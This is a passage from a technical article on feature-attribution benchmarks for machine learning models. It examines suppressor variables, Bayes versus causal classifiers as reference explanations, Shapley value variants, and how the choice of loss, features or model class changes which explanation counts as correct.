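- **Multiplicative:** the layout is the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
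- **Rigid:** a single T or L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **Exclusive-or:** both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether their signs match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. That makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images. Smoothing creates suppressors, because background pixels next to a shape then reveal the noise underneath it. This helps the models predict the label. On the linear task, the three types of model had accuracies of 88% to 90% with independent noise and at least 99.9% with smoothed noise, even though the signal was weaker in the smoothed version.

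Clark and colleagues tested 16 explainers and found that none was best overall. In most cases the explainers did worse with smoothed noise, which fits the suppressor account. On the rigid and exclusive-or tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector called the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the explainers. The filter processes the image without access to the model, so its score can't measure how well it explains the model. It does well because the shapes have clear outlines and the ground truth is the location of the shapes. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the rigid task, where the shapes had to stand out strongly for the models to learn them.

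PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but generalized poorly to the nonlinear ones, except for exclusive-or, where they did best. They tend to recover the complete pattern of both shapes, and in that task both shapes are always present.

More recently, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted Pattern to individual predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, has two steps:

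1. It fits a linear model around the input, as LIME does, to approximate the classifier there.
2. It takes the training examples near the input, computes the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divides by the variance of that output. A regularization term keeps the result stable when there are few examples.

PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explainers on the exclusive-or and rigid tasks, but the edge detectors matched or beat it on the rigid task with smoothed noise. They lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the outlines are softer and the backgrounds more complicated.

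All the methods in this comparison probably score better than they would in practice, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings to bring its maps close to the ground truth on validation images. The comparison between methods is fair, but someone explaining a model trained on real data has no ground truth to tune against.

### Why deletion scores reward credit for suppressors

Explainers that fail these benchmarks get better deletion scores. At x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1, the Bayes classifier predicts Y = −1 with probability 0.97. Suppose the test replaces deleted features with their average, 0. Deleting the suppressor, X₂, first changes the classifier's score to 0.5 and lowers the probability of Y = −1 to 0.03. Deleting X₁ first raises that probability to 0.999. An explainer that ranks the suppressor first therefore does much better on the test.

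Replacing X₂ with 0 also lowers accuracy across the whole dataset, from 0.969 to 0.868. Shuffling it lowers accuracy to 0.809, which is worse than using X₁ alone, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in X₁. Wilming and colleagues therefore treat deletion tests as explainers in their own right and find that these tests also lack the association property. So a good deletion score can't show whether an explainer should have credited a suppressor.

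### Is the credit a mistake?

Crediting X₂ describes the model correctly. If the sensor that measures X₂ broke and returned only zeros, the error rate would rise from 3% to 13%. An engineer who removed X₂ as unimportant would cause the same increase. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones.

Critics object to crediting suppressors because people take the credit to mean that the feature is related to the label. A doctor who sees a feature marked as important will tend to assume it has something to do with the disease, and a patient may try to change it. Changing a suppressor can alter the model's prediction but not the disease.

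The misunderstanding can also lead an auditor to reject the better model. Suppose X₂ records a protected attribute, such as sex or age. The Bayes classifier gives the attribute a large weight, but its score is independent of the attribute. The cruder model, whose score is x₁, gives the attribute no weight, but its score has a correlation of 0.53 with the attribute. An auditor who used the gradient to look for discrimination would flag the Bayes classifier and clear the cruder model.

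Haufe and colleagues even question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. They argue that in Example B, an intervention on X₂ would not affect the output. This is true of an intervention in the world, where raising X₂ by 1 lowers X₁ by 1 and leaves their sum unchanged. But if only the model's input changes, as when a clerk mistypes X₂ and leaves X₁ as it was, the output changes by the full amount of the error, so the model seems to use X₂ in the ordinary sense of the word.

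The suppressor X₂ carries no information about the label on its own, but it does once X₁ is known. When X₁ is 0.5, learning that X₂ is 1 changes the probability of Y = 1 from 0.78 to 0.03. The association property doesn't capture this because, unlike the Bayes posterior, it considers each feature in isolation.

### The property and exclusive-or

Testing each feature separately for association with the label can miss features that predict it only in combination. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing either coin alone leaves the probability that Y = 1 at one half, but knowing both determines Y. Neither coin is associated with Y on its own, so an explainer with the association property must give both of them zero, even for a model that is always right and needs both.

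This conflicts with one of the uses Haufe and colleagues have in mind. They argue that an explainer also needs the association property when scientists hope to discover that a disease depends on a complex interaction between genes. If the interaction were a pure exclusive-or, the property would prevent the explainer from reporting it.

A natural fix is to count a feature as important if it is associated with the label once the other features are known. Both coins then count as important, but so do the suppressors in Examples A and B.

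No purely statistical rule can separate the two cases. Suppose instead that Y is a fair coin, X₂ is a second, independent coin that represents noise, as in Example B, and X₁ is a copy of Y that gets flipped whenever X₂ is 1. Y is still 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, and every combination of the three values has the same probability as before, although both features cause the label in the earlier setup and neither does in this one.

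XAI-TRIS counts every pixel of both tetrominoes as important in the exclusive-or task, which avoids an empty ground truth. No single pixel is associated with the class in this task, because the T is brighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half, and the same is true of the L. The rule is therefore not equivalent to defining importance by statistical association, although Clark and colleagues state that it is. Their broader wording, which also admits features associated with the label "by construction", does cover the task. In a later description of the benchmark, *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions the equivalence only for the linear and multiplicative tasks, where it holds.

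The same difficulty affects the example that Gjølbye and colleagues use to motivate PatternLocal. It has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best classifier recovers the signals by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient credit x₃, while PatternLocal gives it almost no credit. But x₁ and x₂ are not associated with the label either, since each signal is equally likely to have either sign whatever the value of the other. PatternLocal usefully separates the signals from the disturbance, but it violates the strict property by crediting x₁ and x₂.

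The derivation also relies on a convenient choice of neighborhood. PatternLocal gives x₃ a weight of exactly zero if the covariances between features near the input match those in the whole dataset, which requires a very wide neighborhood. In a very narrow neighborhood, the features vary almost independently, and the method returns weights proportional to those of the linear approximation, including the weight on x₃. PatternLocal removes less of the suppressor's weight as the neighborhood narrows.

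### Do a Bayes classifier's gradients ignore distractors?

A theorem in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) appears to contradict all this. It is part of an explanation of why the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs tend to highlight the object in an image. According to the theorem, the Bayes classifier's gradients do so too. If this were true in general, the gradient of an ideal model would assign no importance to suppressors.

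They divide each input into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the set of features selected by the smallest mask for which the distribution of the remaining features is independent of the label. Those remaining features are the distractor. In a photograph of a cat or a dog, the animal would be the signal and the background the distractor. Their Theorem 2 states that the input gradients of a Bayes classifier lie on the "signal manifold", which implies that the gradient is zero for every distractor feature.

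Example A satisfies the definition but not the conclusion. X₂ is independent of the label and X₁ is not, so a mask that selects only X₁ is as small as possible, which makes X₂ the distractor. But the gradient of the Bayes classifier's score is (1, −1.01) at every input. The gradient of the posterior is a positive multiple of this, so its component for X₂ is never zero.

To see what is missing, write s for the signal and d for the distractor. By Bayes' rule,

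p(y | s, d) = p(y | s) × p(d | s, y) / p(d | s)

The posterior depends on d unless the last fraction equals 1, meaning that d is independent of the label *given the signal*. The definition requires only that d be independent of the label without conditioning on the signal. In Example A, conditional independence fails. When X₁ is 0.5, the average value of X₂ is −0.32 if Y = 1 and 0.95 if Y = −1, so a high value of X₂ is evidence for Y = −1.

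In the main text of the paper, Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient of the density p(x | y) into a signal part and a distractor part and label the distractor part "independent of y", which the definition does not guarantee. The density describes the signal and the distractor jointly, so its gradient also depends on how the two vary together, and that can differ between classes.

The definition has the same gap when the label is the exclusive-or of coins A and B. Each coin alone is independent of the label, so a mask that selects only A meets the definition and makes B a distractor, but a mask that selects only B also meets it and makes A the distractor. Predicting the label requires both coins, yet the definition allows either one to be the distractor and does not determine which.

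With the stronger condition, the theorem's conclusion about distractors follows from the equation above. Both coins then belong to the signal, and so do both features in Example A. In photographs, cats and dogs must still appear against the same backgrounds equally often, but the background must also give no information about the lighting, the camera or anything else that changes how the animal looks, unless the animal's pixels already reveal it.

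## The classifier that uses only the causes of the label

The exclusive-or example showed that two datasets can have the same probabilities even though the features cause the label in one and not in the other. A reference computed from the probabilities alone must therefore be the same for both datasets, but a reference based on causes can differ between them. The causal classifier predicts the label from its direct causes. It excludes every other feature, including suppressors and effects of the label, even when they would improve the prediction.

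### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes. The label's causal parents are the variables with arrows into it. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) describes the system behind such a graph with structural equations. Each equation computes one variable from its parents and random noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. In the running example, Y is a noisy copy of C, and E is a noisy copy of Y.

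An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(E = 1) means setting E to 1 regardless of Y, for example by writing "positive" on every test report. This infects nobody, so P(Y = 1 | do(E = 1)) is still 0.5, although P(Y = 1 | E = 1) is 0.9. Exposing everyone to the virus raises the infection rate to P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 0.75. This equals P(Y = 1 | C = 1) because nothing else in the example affects both C and Y.

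### The definition

Let PA stand for the parents of Y that appear in the dataset. The causal classifier starts from the probability of the label given those parents alone,

q(x) = P(Y = 1 | X_PA = x_PA)

and picks the more probable label:

h_c(x) = 1 if q(x) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If the dataset contains no parents of the label, q(x) is the label's overall frequency, so the classifier gives the same answer for every input.

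In the running example, the label's only parent is C. The causal classifier outputs C and is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for the Bayes classifier. At C = 1, E = 1, the interventional Shapley values for the causal classifier's decision are 0.5 for C and 0 for E, the reverse of those for the Bayes classifier.

The data distribution determines the Bayes classifier, but it does not determine the causal classifier. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, stresses that a statistical model describes only what we observe, and that we can't infer causes from observational data without some assumptions that the data cannot refute. In the running example, C, Y and E have the same joint probabilities if we reverse both arrows, or if Y causes both of the other variables:

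| Causal graph | Parents of Y | Causal classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → Y → E | C | outputs C | 75% |
| C ← Y ← E | E | outputs E | 90% |
| C ← Y → E | none | constant | 50% |

The Bayes classifier outputs E in all three cases.

The label's parents also depend on which variables the dataset includes. Suppose it also included the patient's viral load, V, and exposure led to infection only by raising V, so that C → V → Y. Then V would be the only parent, and the causal classifier would not use C. Exposure would still cause infection, and it would still be relevant under Raskutti and colleagues' definition, which covers any feature whose manipulation changes the distribution of the label. Anyone who builds a benchmark that rewards explainers for finding "the causes" has to specify whether that means the direct causes or all of them.

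### Causes of the label and causes of the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use another sense of "cause", in which an algorithm's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. They distinguish a person's true feature from the value entered into the model. If a model outputs the test result E, entering a different result changes the output, so E is a cause of the output in this sense, even though it is an effect of the infection.

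The two senses can disagree about every feature. For the Bayes classifier in the running example, E causes the output but not the label, and C causes the label but not the output.

Janzing and colleagues use the distinction to settle how an explainer should fill in absent features. Someone who changes one input on the keyboard leaves the others alone, so the absent inputs should keep their usual distribution:

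E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the interventional form of Shapley values. "Interventional" refers to intervening on the model's inputs, so computing these values doesn't require a causal graph of the world.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, do need that graph. They imagine an intervention on the real feature and let its consequences spread to other features before the model reads them. Exposing a patient to the virus, for instance, raises the chance of a positive test to 0.7. At C = 1, E = 1, the three forms divide the credit as follows:

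| Model | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs E | C 0, E 0.5 | C 0.1, E 0.4 | C 0.1, E 0.4 |
| Outputs C | C 0.5, E 0 | C 0.4, E 0.1 | C 0.5, E 0 |

The causal form improves on the conditional form for the model that outputs C, because faking a test result does not change whether the patient was exposed. But it still gives E most of the credit when the model outputs E. It measures effects on the model's output, not on the label, so a high causal Shapley value doesn't mean that a feature causes the label.

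Even when the graph is known, researchers disagree about how to share credit between a cause and its effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, examine seven existing variants of the Shapley value and object to all of them. One variant always adds causes before their effects. For the model that outputs E, it gives 0.2 to C and 0.3 to E. They object that this order never gives a cause a share of the gains from combining it with its effect. They propose assigning credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features.

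### Why the causes give the best worst case

The main theoretical argument for the causal classifier concerns data that change after training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a set of distributions in which the label always depends on its parents in the same way but everything else may differ, including how common each value of the parents is and how the other features relate to the label. They prove that no continuous function of the features has a lower worst-case squared error over this set than the average label given the parents. For a label of 0 or 1, that average is the probability q(x).

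The result holds only if the dataset includes every parent of the label and the label's mechanism stays fixed. A more infectious variant of the virus would break the second condition, because exposure would lead to infection more often.

To prove this, we start with any distribution in the set, keep the parents and the label as they are, and redraw all the other features at random, independently of both. The new distribution is also in the set, and its redrawn features carry no information about the label, so no predictor can have a lower error on it than the causal one. The causal predictor ignores the redrawn features, so its error is the same on both distributions. Any other predictor therefore does at least as badly on the new distribution as the causal predictor does on the original. Since this holds for every starting distribution, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error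 than the causal one.

In the running example, redrawing E means replacing the test with a coin toss. Predicting the label from C is still right 75% of the time, but predicting it from E is now right only half the time. The squared error of q(x) stays at 0.188, while the original Bayes posterior's rises from 0.080 to 0.335. The set also contains distributions in which the test is always wrong, and under these the Bayes classifier misclassifies every patient.

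### When changes are limited

A test that always gives the wrong answer is not a realistic worry in most clinics. Suppose we know that E matches Y at least 80% of the time. Following E is then safer than following C, which is right only 75% of the time. No rule can guarantee more than 80% accuracy, because if E matches Y exactly 80% of the time, E favors its value by odds of four to one and C by only three to one, so the best prediction always follows E.

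The loss determines how far the test must deteriorate before the causal reference has the better worst case. If we count mistakes, following C is better once the match can fall below 75%. If we score probabilities by squared error, E remains useful until the match can fall to 50%, where E carries no information. If the match is guaranteed to be at least 80% for each value of C, the best choice is the posterior computed for a match of exactly 80%. This posterior uses both features, and its worst-case squared error is 0.132, compared with 0.188 for q(x).

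Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out more exact conditions. They write the label as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is noise that may share hidden causes with the features. The squared error of any predictor g then splits into three parts:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

The middle part is the same for every predictor. Any predictor other than f has a larger first part, which it can offset only through the last part, by using features that carry information about the noise, such as effects of the label. The test result helps because it shows whether an exposed patient escaped the disease.

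An intervention that makes the features independent of the hidden causes reduces the last part to zero. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the set of possible changes contains even one such intervention, no predictor does better than f in the worst case. In the coin example, one possible world in which the test is useless is enough. Their equation describes numerical labels with additive noise, so it does not cover a yes-or-no label, but the same reasoning applies. For linear models, f is also the only best choice if interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction.

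When neither condition holds, a function other than f may have a better worst case, but its average squared distance from f is at most four times the variance of the noise. Its guarantee holds only if we are right about what might change. Someone who relies on E because of the 80% guarantee will be right only 60% of the time if the match drops to 60%, and would have done better with C.

Some changes give no reason to discard the effects. If exposure becomes more common but the test stays equally reliable, the posterior given C and E does not change, and it remains the best predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore search their training data for any set of features with a stable relationship to the label, and choose the stable set that predicts best. If all the training datasets have the same distribution, their method keeps every feature. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021)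 selects, from several stable relationships, the one with the best worst-case performance.

### Missing parents and hidden confounding

Outside simulations, finding the parents is hard. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the features of 16 real prediction tasks by consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes they had 25 features and felt confident about only four causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They noted that researchers still debate whether sex, which nobody can manipulate, is a proper cause at all. A broader list of features that might be causes had 17 entries, including obesity. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase a patient's weight, and a causal graph without loops has no room for both arrows. Six features, including high blood pressure,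 were probably effects. (In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature predicted better in new settings than models restricted to causes.)

The causal classifier can use only the parents included in the dataset. If the dataset in the running example contained E but not C, the classifier would be constant. SynthGauss, the generator from OpenXAI, also has a hidden parent, because a point's cluster affects its label but is not one of the features.

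A hidden parent does more damage if it also affects an observed one, which is called confounding. Suppose a gene that nobody recorded affects both exposure and infection:

- Half of the population has the gene, and C matches the gene 75% of the time.
- The probability of infection starts at 0.5.
- Exposure raises it by 0.1, and no exposure lowers it by 0.1.
- Having the gene raises it by 0.3, and not having it lowers it by 0.3.

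Three quarters of exposed people have the gene, so on average their genes add 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15 to their risk. Their probability of infection is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75, as in the original example. But if a researcher exposed a random half of the population, genes would no longer differ between the groups, and the probability for exposed people would be 0.6.

The causal classifier still outputs C and is still right 75% of the time on the original data. In the experiment it is right 60% of the time, so its accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the features change. It also exaggerates the importance of exposure. An explanation of q(x) for an exposed patient credits C with 0.25, although exposure itself adds only 0.1.

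A benchmark designer who wrote the equations could use the true effect of 0.1 as the reference instead. A model trained on C and Y cannot learn this effect, because the data look the same with or without the gene. Christiansen and colleagues point out the same problem for a linear Gaussian model with a single feature, where the observed data generally do not determine the causal function. If the reference is the true effect, an explainer could describe a well-trained model perfectly and still not match it.

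### When every feature is an effect of the label

In medical diagnosis, the label is a disease and the features are often its symptoms. When they are, none of the features causes the label, so the causal classifier is constant. Its gradient is zero everywhere, and so are all forms of its Shapley values. The same is true of Example A, where the label influences X₁ and nothing influences the label.

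A reference of zeros is useless for grading explainers. Its correlation with an explainer's scores is undefined, and if a benchmark measures distance instead, an explainer that returns zero for every feature of every model gets the best score. Zero is still the right answer for every symptom if someone is looking for a treatment. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom does not treat the condition behind it, even if it changes the model's output.

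Tasks like this are common. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) classified nine regression datasets as causal, meaning that the features cause the target, and seven as anticausal, meaning that the target causes at least some of the features. It then tested the prediction that unlabeled examples help only in the anticausal case. Unlabeled examples show only how the features are distributed. If the features cause the label, their distribution should reveal nothing about the mechanism that turns them into a label. If the label causes the features, each label produces its own cluster of examples, and unlabeled data help to locate the clusters.

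As predicted, unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets and made little difference on the causal ones. The p-value for the anticausal group was 0.0156, the smallest the two-sided test can give for seven datasets. But the researchers relied on their own judgment to sort the datasets into causal and anticausal.

### Images

For images, researchers disagree even about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three opinions about handwritten digits. One is that the label causes the image, because the writer decides to write a 7 and then draws it. Another is that the image causes the label, because an annotator looks at the finished drawing and types "7". The third is that hidden factors, such as the writer's intention, may cause both.

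If the image causes the label, all the pixels are its parents, and the causal classifier is the same as the Bayes classifier. Under either of the other two opinions, no pixel is a parent of the label, so the classifier is constant and every pixel gets an importance of zero. None of the three opinions gives a reference that marks the digit but not a suppressor in the background.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* cites the fact that unlabeled images usually improve image classifiers as evidence that the label causes the features. But *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* predicts the same improvement when a hidden factor causes both.

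Pixels also make poor causal variables. The same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in another, so no fixed equation connects it to the label. Intervening on a pixel changes the photograph but not the animal in it.

In synthetic images, the causal direction between features and label is known, but it is often the opposite of what a causal reading of the benchmark requires. In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, the class determines the tetromino, so an explainer that recovers the ground-truth mask has found effects of the label rather than its causes.

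### Benchmarks that treat causes as the correct answer

Several recent benchmarks do score explainers against causes. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, simulated a dataset in which smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and both lead people to drink more coffee:

risk = 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise

coffee = 2 × smoking + stress + noise

Coffee correlates with the risk but does not cause it, so they expect a good explainer to give coffee a score near zero. To get reference scores for the other two features, they ran SHAP again without coffee, which gave 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress. Kernel SHAP, a standard version of SHAP, gave 3.24 for smoking, 0.36 for stress and 1.95 for coffee. Their own method, Causal SHAP, gave 5.35, 0.26 and 0.

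Ng and colleagues conclude that Kernel SHAP confuses correlation with causation, but it seems more likely that the trained model used coffee as a predictor. The best possible predictor ignores coffee, because it adds no information once smoking and stress are known, so the Bayes and causal references agree here. Kernel SHAP uses the interventional form, which gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, so its score of 1.95 suggests that the trained model did not ignore coffee. The model may have used the coffee column because it combines information about smoking and stress. If so, Kernel SHAP explained the model correctly and was scored lower for doing so.

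The published error scores leave out coffee. The scores of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 3.92 for Kernel SHAP match the sum of the squared differences for smoking and stress alone, although the table lists them as root mean squared errors.

Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's contribution by the size of that feature's estimated causal effect on the label, then rescales the scores so that they add up to the model's output minus its average. A feature with no causal path to the label, such as coffee, therefore gets zero whatever the model does. In the running example, for a model that outputs E, this formula gives C all the credit, 0.5, and E none, which would seriously mislead anyone trying to find out how the model works.

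A second dataset from Ng and colleagues shows the difference between parents and more distant causes. In it, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which affects the risk of heart disease. Only body mass index affects the risk directly, so the causal classifier would use it alone. The reference scores, however, cover only diet and sleep.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) scores explainers against effects on the model's output. Its method extends Integrated Gradients so that a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features. In the first test, the researchers simulated data from known equations and trained a linear model. The reference for each feature was the change in the model's average output when an intervention moved that feature from a baseline to its actual value, with the features at the top of the graph held fixed. For those top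 features, the new method ranked the effects almost perfectly, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did much worse. But the new method had access to the true equations, and ordinary Integrated Gradients does not try to measure effects that pass through other features.

Their other tests used gene activity. In a simulation of developing cells, a network predicted how much simulated time had passed, and the correct explanation was the set of regulator genes that drive the simulation. In real data, a network predicted whether researchers had treated a cell with interferon, a protein that triggers immune defenses. The new method ranked regulators higher than Integrated Gradients did in both tests. In the interferon task, however, every feature is an effect of the label, because the treatment changes gene activity. The regulators affect other genes but not whether a cell was treated. A classifier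 that used only the causes of the label would therefore have no features to use and would give the same output for every cell.

On the interferon data, ordinary Integrated Gradients was better at ranking the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. Those genes may well be the ones a network would use to recognize the treatment. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method is true to the data rather than to the model and is not meant for debugging.

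*CAS* (2026) computes its reference without a model. Its simulated patients have six background characteristics and may receive any combination of three treatments. The outcome follows a known formula, so the benchmark can compute the exact outcome for all eight combinations. It then uses Shapley values to divide the total effect among the treatments, giving no credit to the background characteristics. For a patient whose characteristics are all zero, in the version with moderate interactions, the treatments add 1, 0.35 and 0.55 on their own. Combining the first two adds 0.9, and combining the last two subtracts 0.75. Splitting each interaction equally between its two treatments gives shares of 1.45, 0.425 and 0.175.

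The benchmark compares such shares with those computed from a random forest trained to predict the outcome. This avoids the problem with coffee, because nobody claims that the scores describe the forest. If the forest has learned the treatments' effects badly, its shares will be wrong even if the Shapley values describe the forest exactly, and that is a real error for a doctor choosing between treatments.

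## Why "the optimal predictor" does not name a single function

A paper could call either the Bayes classifier or the causal classifier "the optimal predictor", because the Bayes classifier has the lowest average loss under one distribution and the causal classifier has the lowest worst-case loss over a certain set of distributions. Even for average loss under a fixed distribution, the phrase doesn't specify the loss function, the available features, the kinds of function allowed, or the output for inputs that never occur. Each of these can change which features the optimal function uses, and therefore which explanation a benchmark counts as correct.

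### The loss

Following E makes the fewest mistakes in the running example, but a clinic may consider some mistakes worse than others. If a false alarm has loss a and a missed infection has loss b, predicting infection minimizes expected loss when the probability of infection is at least a/(a + b).

Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 0.8, and the posterior exceeds it only when both features are 1, so the best rule is "C and E". If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.2. An exposed patient with a negative test has a posterior of 0.25, which is now above the threshold, so the best rule becomes "C or E".

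Neural networks usually train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The posterior minimizes log loss, so this optimum uses both features in graded form. The table shows the interventional Shapley values of each optimum at C = 1, E = 1:

| Loss | Optimal predictor | Credit for C | Credit for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | E | 0 | 0.5 |
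| False alarm four times as costly | C and E | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Miss four times as costly | C or E | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Log loss | posterior probability | 0.107 | 0.357 |

C gets anything from none of the credit to half of it, although the data are the same in every row.

Asking for a probability instead of a label still doesn't determine a single optimal predictor. Suppose the true probability of infection is 0.75 and we score a model's output p by its absolute error. The expected error is 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p, which is lowest at p = 1. Minimizing absolute error therefore pushes every output to 0 or 1, and the optimum is again E. Losses whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability, such as log loss and squared error, are called proper. Gopalan and Hu note that minimizing a proper loss over a family of predictors finds the member closest to the posterior, but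 each loss measures distance differently. If the family doesn't contain the posterior, two proper losses can select different members.

### The available features

If the dataset contains C but not E, the best predictor outputs C, and C gets all the credit, which is 0.5 when C = 1. Adding E to the dataset reduces C's credit to zero.

Now suppose that a second laboratory tests each patient. Its result, E₂, also matches Y 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's. The Bayes classifier is now a majority vote of the three features. When the two tests agree, it follows them. When they disagree, which happens for 18% of patients, they cancel out and it follows C. When all three features are 1, the interventional form gives 0.147 to C and 0.177 to each test.

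C therefore gets 0.5 with no test in the dataset, 0 with one test and 0.147 with two. In all three datasets, exposure causes infection in the same way and C is the label's only parent.

### The model class, the sample and the computation

"Optimal" often means the best model of a certain kind. Suppose again that the label is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, A and B. The Bayes classifier needs both coins, but a linear model that minimizes squared error uses neither, because neither is associated with the label on its own. The linear model outputs 0.5 for every input, so both coins get zero credit.

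If we count mistakes instead, four linear classifiers tie for best, and all of them use both coins. Each is wrong on one of the four inputs, so it is right 75% of the time, and no linear classifier can do better. "A or B" is wrong only when both coins are 1, "not both" only when both are 0, "A but not B" only when B alone is 1, and "B but not A" only when A alone is 1. A counts for the label in "A or B" and "A but not B", and against it in the other two.

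A limit on computation can also change which features the optimal predictor uses. Suppose the label is 1 if an odd number of 20 fair coins show heads. The Bayes classifier depends equally on all 20. A decision tree that checks at most 19 coins for each input can do no better than chance, so a tree that always predicts the same label is among the best under this limit. A tree that checks all 20 can be perfect, but it needs about a million leaves.

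The optimum also depends on how much data the model learns from. In the running example, a simple model could estimate the probability of infection as the observed frequency in each group of patients. Grouping by E alone gives two groups, and grouping by C and E gives four. With exact frequencies, including C lowers the squared error by 0.0096. But estimating the two extra frequencies from n training examples adds roughly 0.26/n to the error. With 20 examples this is 0.013, so the model that ignores C predicts better on average. With 100 examples it is 0.0026, so the model that uses both features is better.

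The model class also affects what a reader can learn from a correct explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call an explanation of a prediction informative if it helps a user who already knows the model class and that prediction narrow down how the model could label other inputs. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model can be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth has a low enough limit.

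### Duplicated features

Suppose the clinic stores each test result twice, once in the laboratory's system (E) and once in the patient's file (E′), and the two always match. Rules that output E, E′ or their average all make the same decisions. A majority vote of C, E and E′ does too, because E and E′ always agree and C never breaks a tie. All four rules are optimal when all mistakes are equally bad.

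Their interventional Shapley values differ, as the table shows for C = E = E′ = 1:

| Rule | C | E | E′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E′ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of E and E′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Majority of C, E and E′ | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.192 |

In the last row, C gets more than a fifth of the credit, although it never affects a decision about a real patient. All of its credit comes from imaginary patients whose two records disagree. The rule 2E − E′ also outputs the right value for every real patient, but under this rule E gets a credit of 1 and E′ gets a credit of −0.5.

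Conditional Shapley values are the same for all these rules: 0.067 for C and 0.217 for each copy of the test. They average the output only over inputs that can occur, and the rules all give the same output for those inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that models that agree on the data have the same conditional Shapley values.

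The conditional form has its own problem with duplicates, which change the credit given to other features. Before the clinic added E′, the conditional values for the rule that outputs E were 0.1 for C and 0.4 for E. Adding E′ provides no new information, but it reduces the credit for C by a third and raises the combined credit for the test's two records to 0.433. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives this effect in general and applies it to a fairness audit. If a harmless-looking feature perfectly matches a sensitive one, two audits of the same function can give different results depending on whether the matching feature is counted separately.

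Exact copies are rare in carefully prepared data, but features computed from other features are common. The same paper considers a dataset that contains X₁, X₂ and their product X₃. If the target is that product, a model can return X₃ or multiply X₁ by X₂. Both models predict perfectly on the data, but the interventional form gives X₃ all the credit for the first model and none for the second.

### Inputs that cannot occur

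The four rules disagree because inputs such as E = 1, E′ = 0 have probability zero. The posterior probability of Y = 1 given such an input is zero divided by zero, so the Bayes classifier has no output there. The interventional form still requires one, because keeping E = 1 and drawing E′ at random produces an impossible patient half the time.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayes classifier is uniquely defined where data occur and undefined elsewhere. To define it everywhere, they add noise to the data so that every input becomes possible. They note that one could choose many noisy distributions, and the choice can matter no matter how little noise we add.

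In the clinic, suppose a clerk mistypes each record with the same tiny probability. When the records disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so they cancel out and the Bayes classifier follows C, which makes it a majority vote. But if errors are ten times as common in the patient's file as in the laboratory's system, the Bayes classifier follows the laboratory's record and outputs E. It does so whether the error rates are one in ten and one in a hundred or a million times smaller. As the error rates approach zero, the data in the two cases become the same, but the classifiers remain different, and only one of them uses C.

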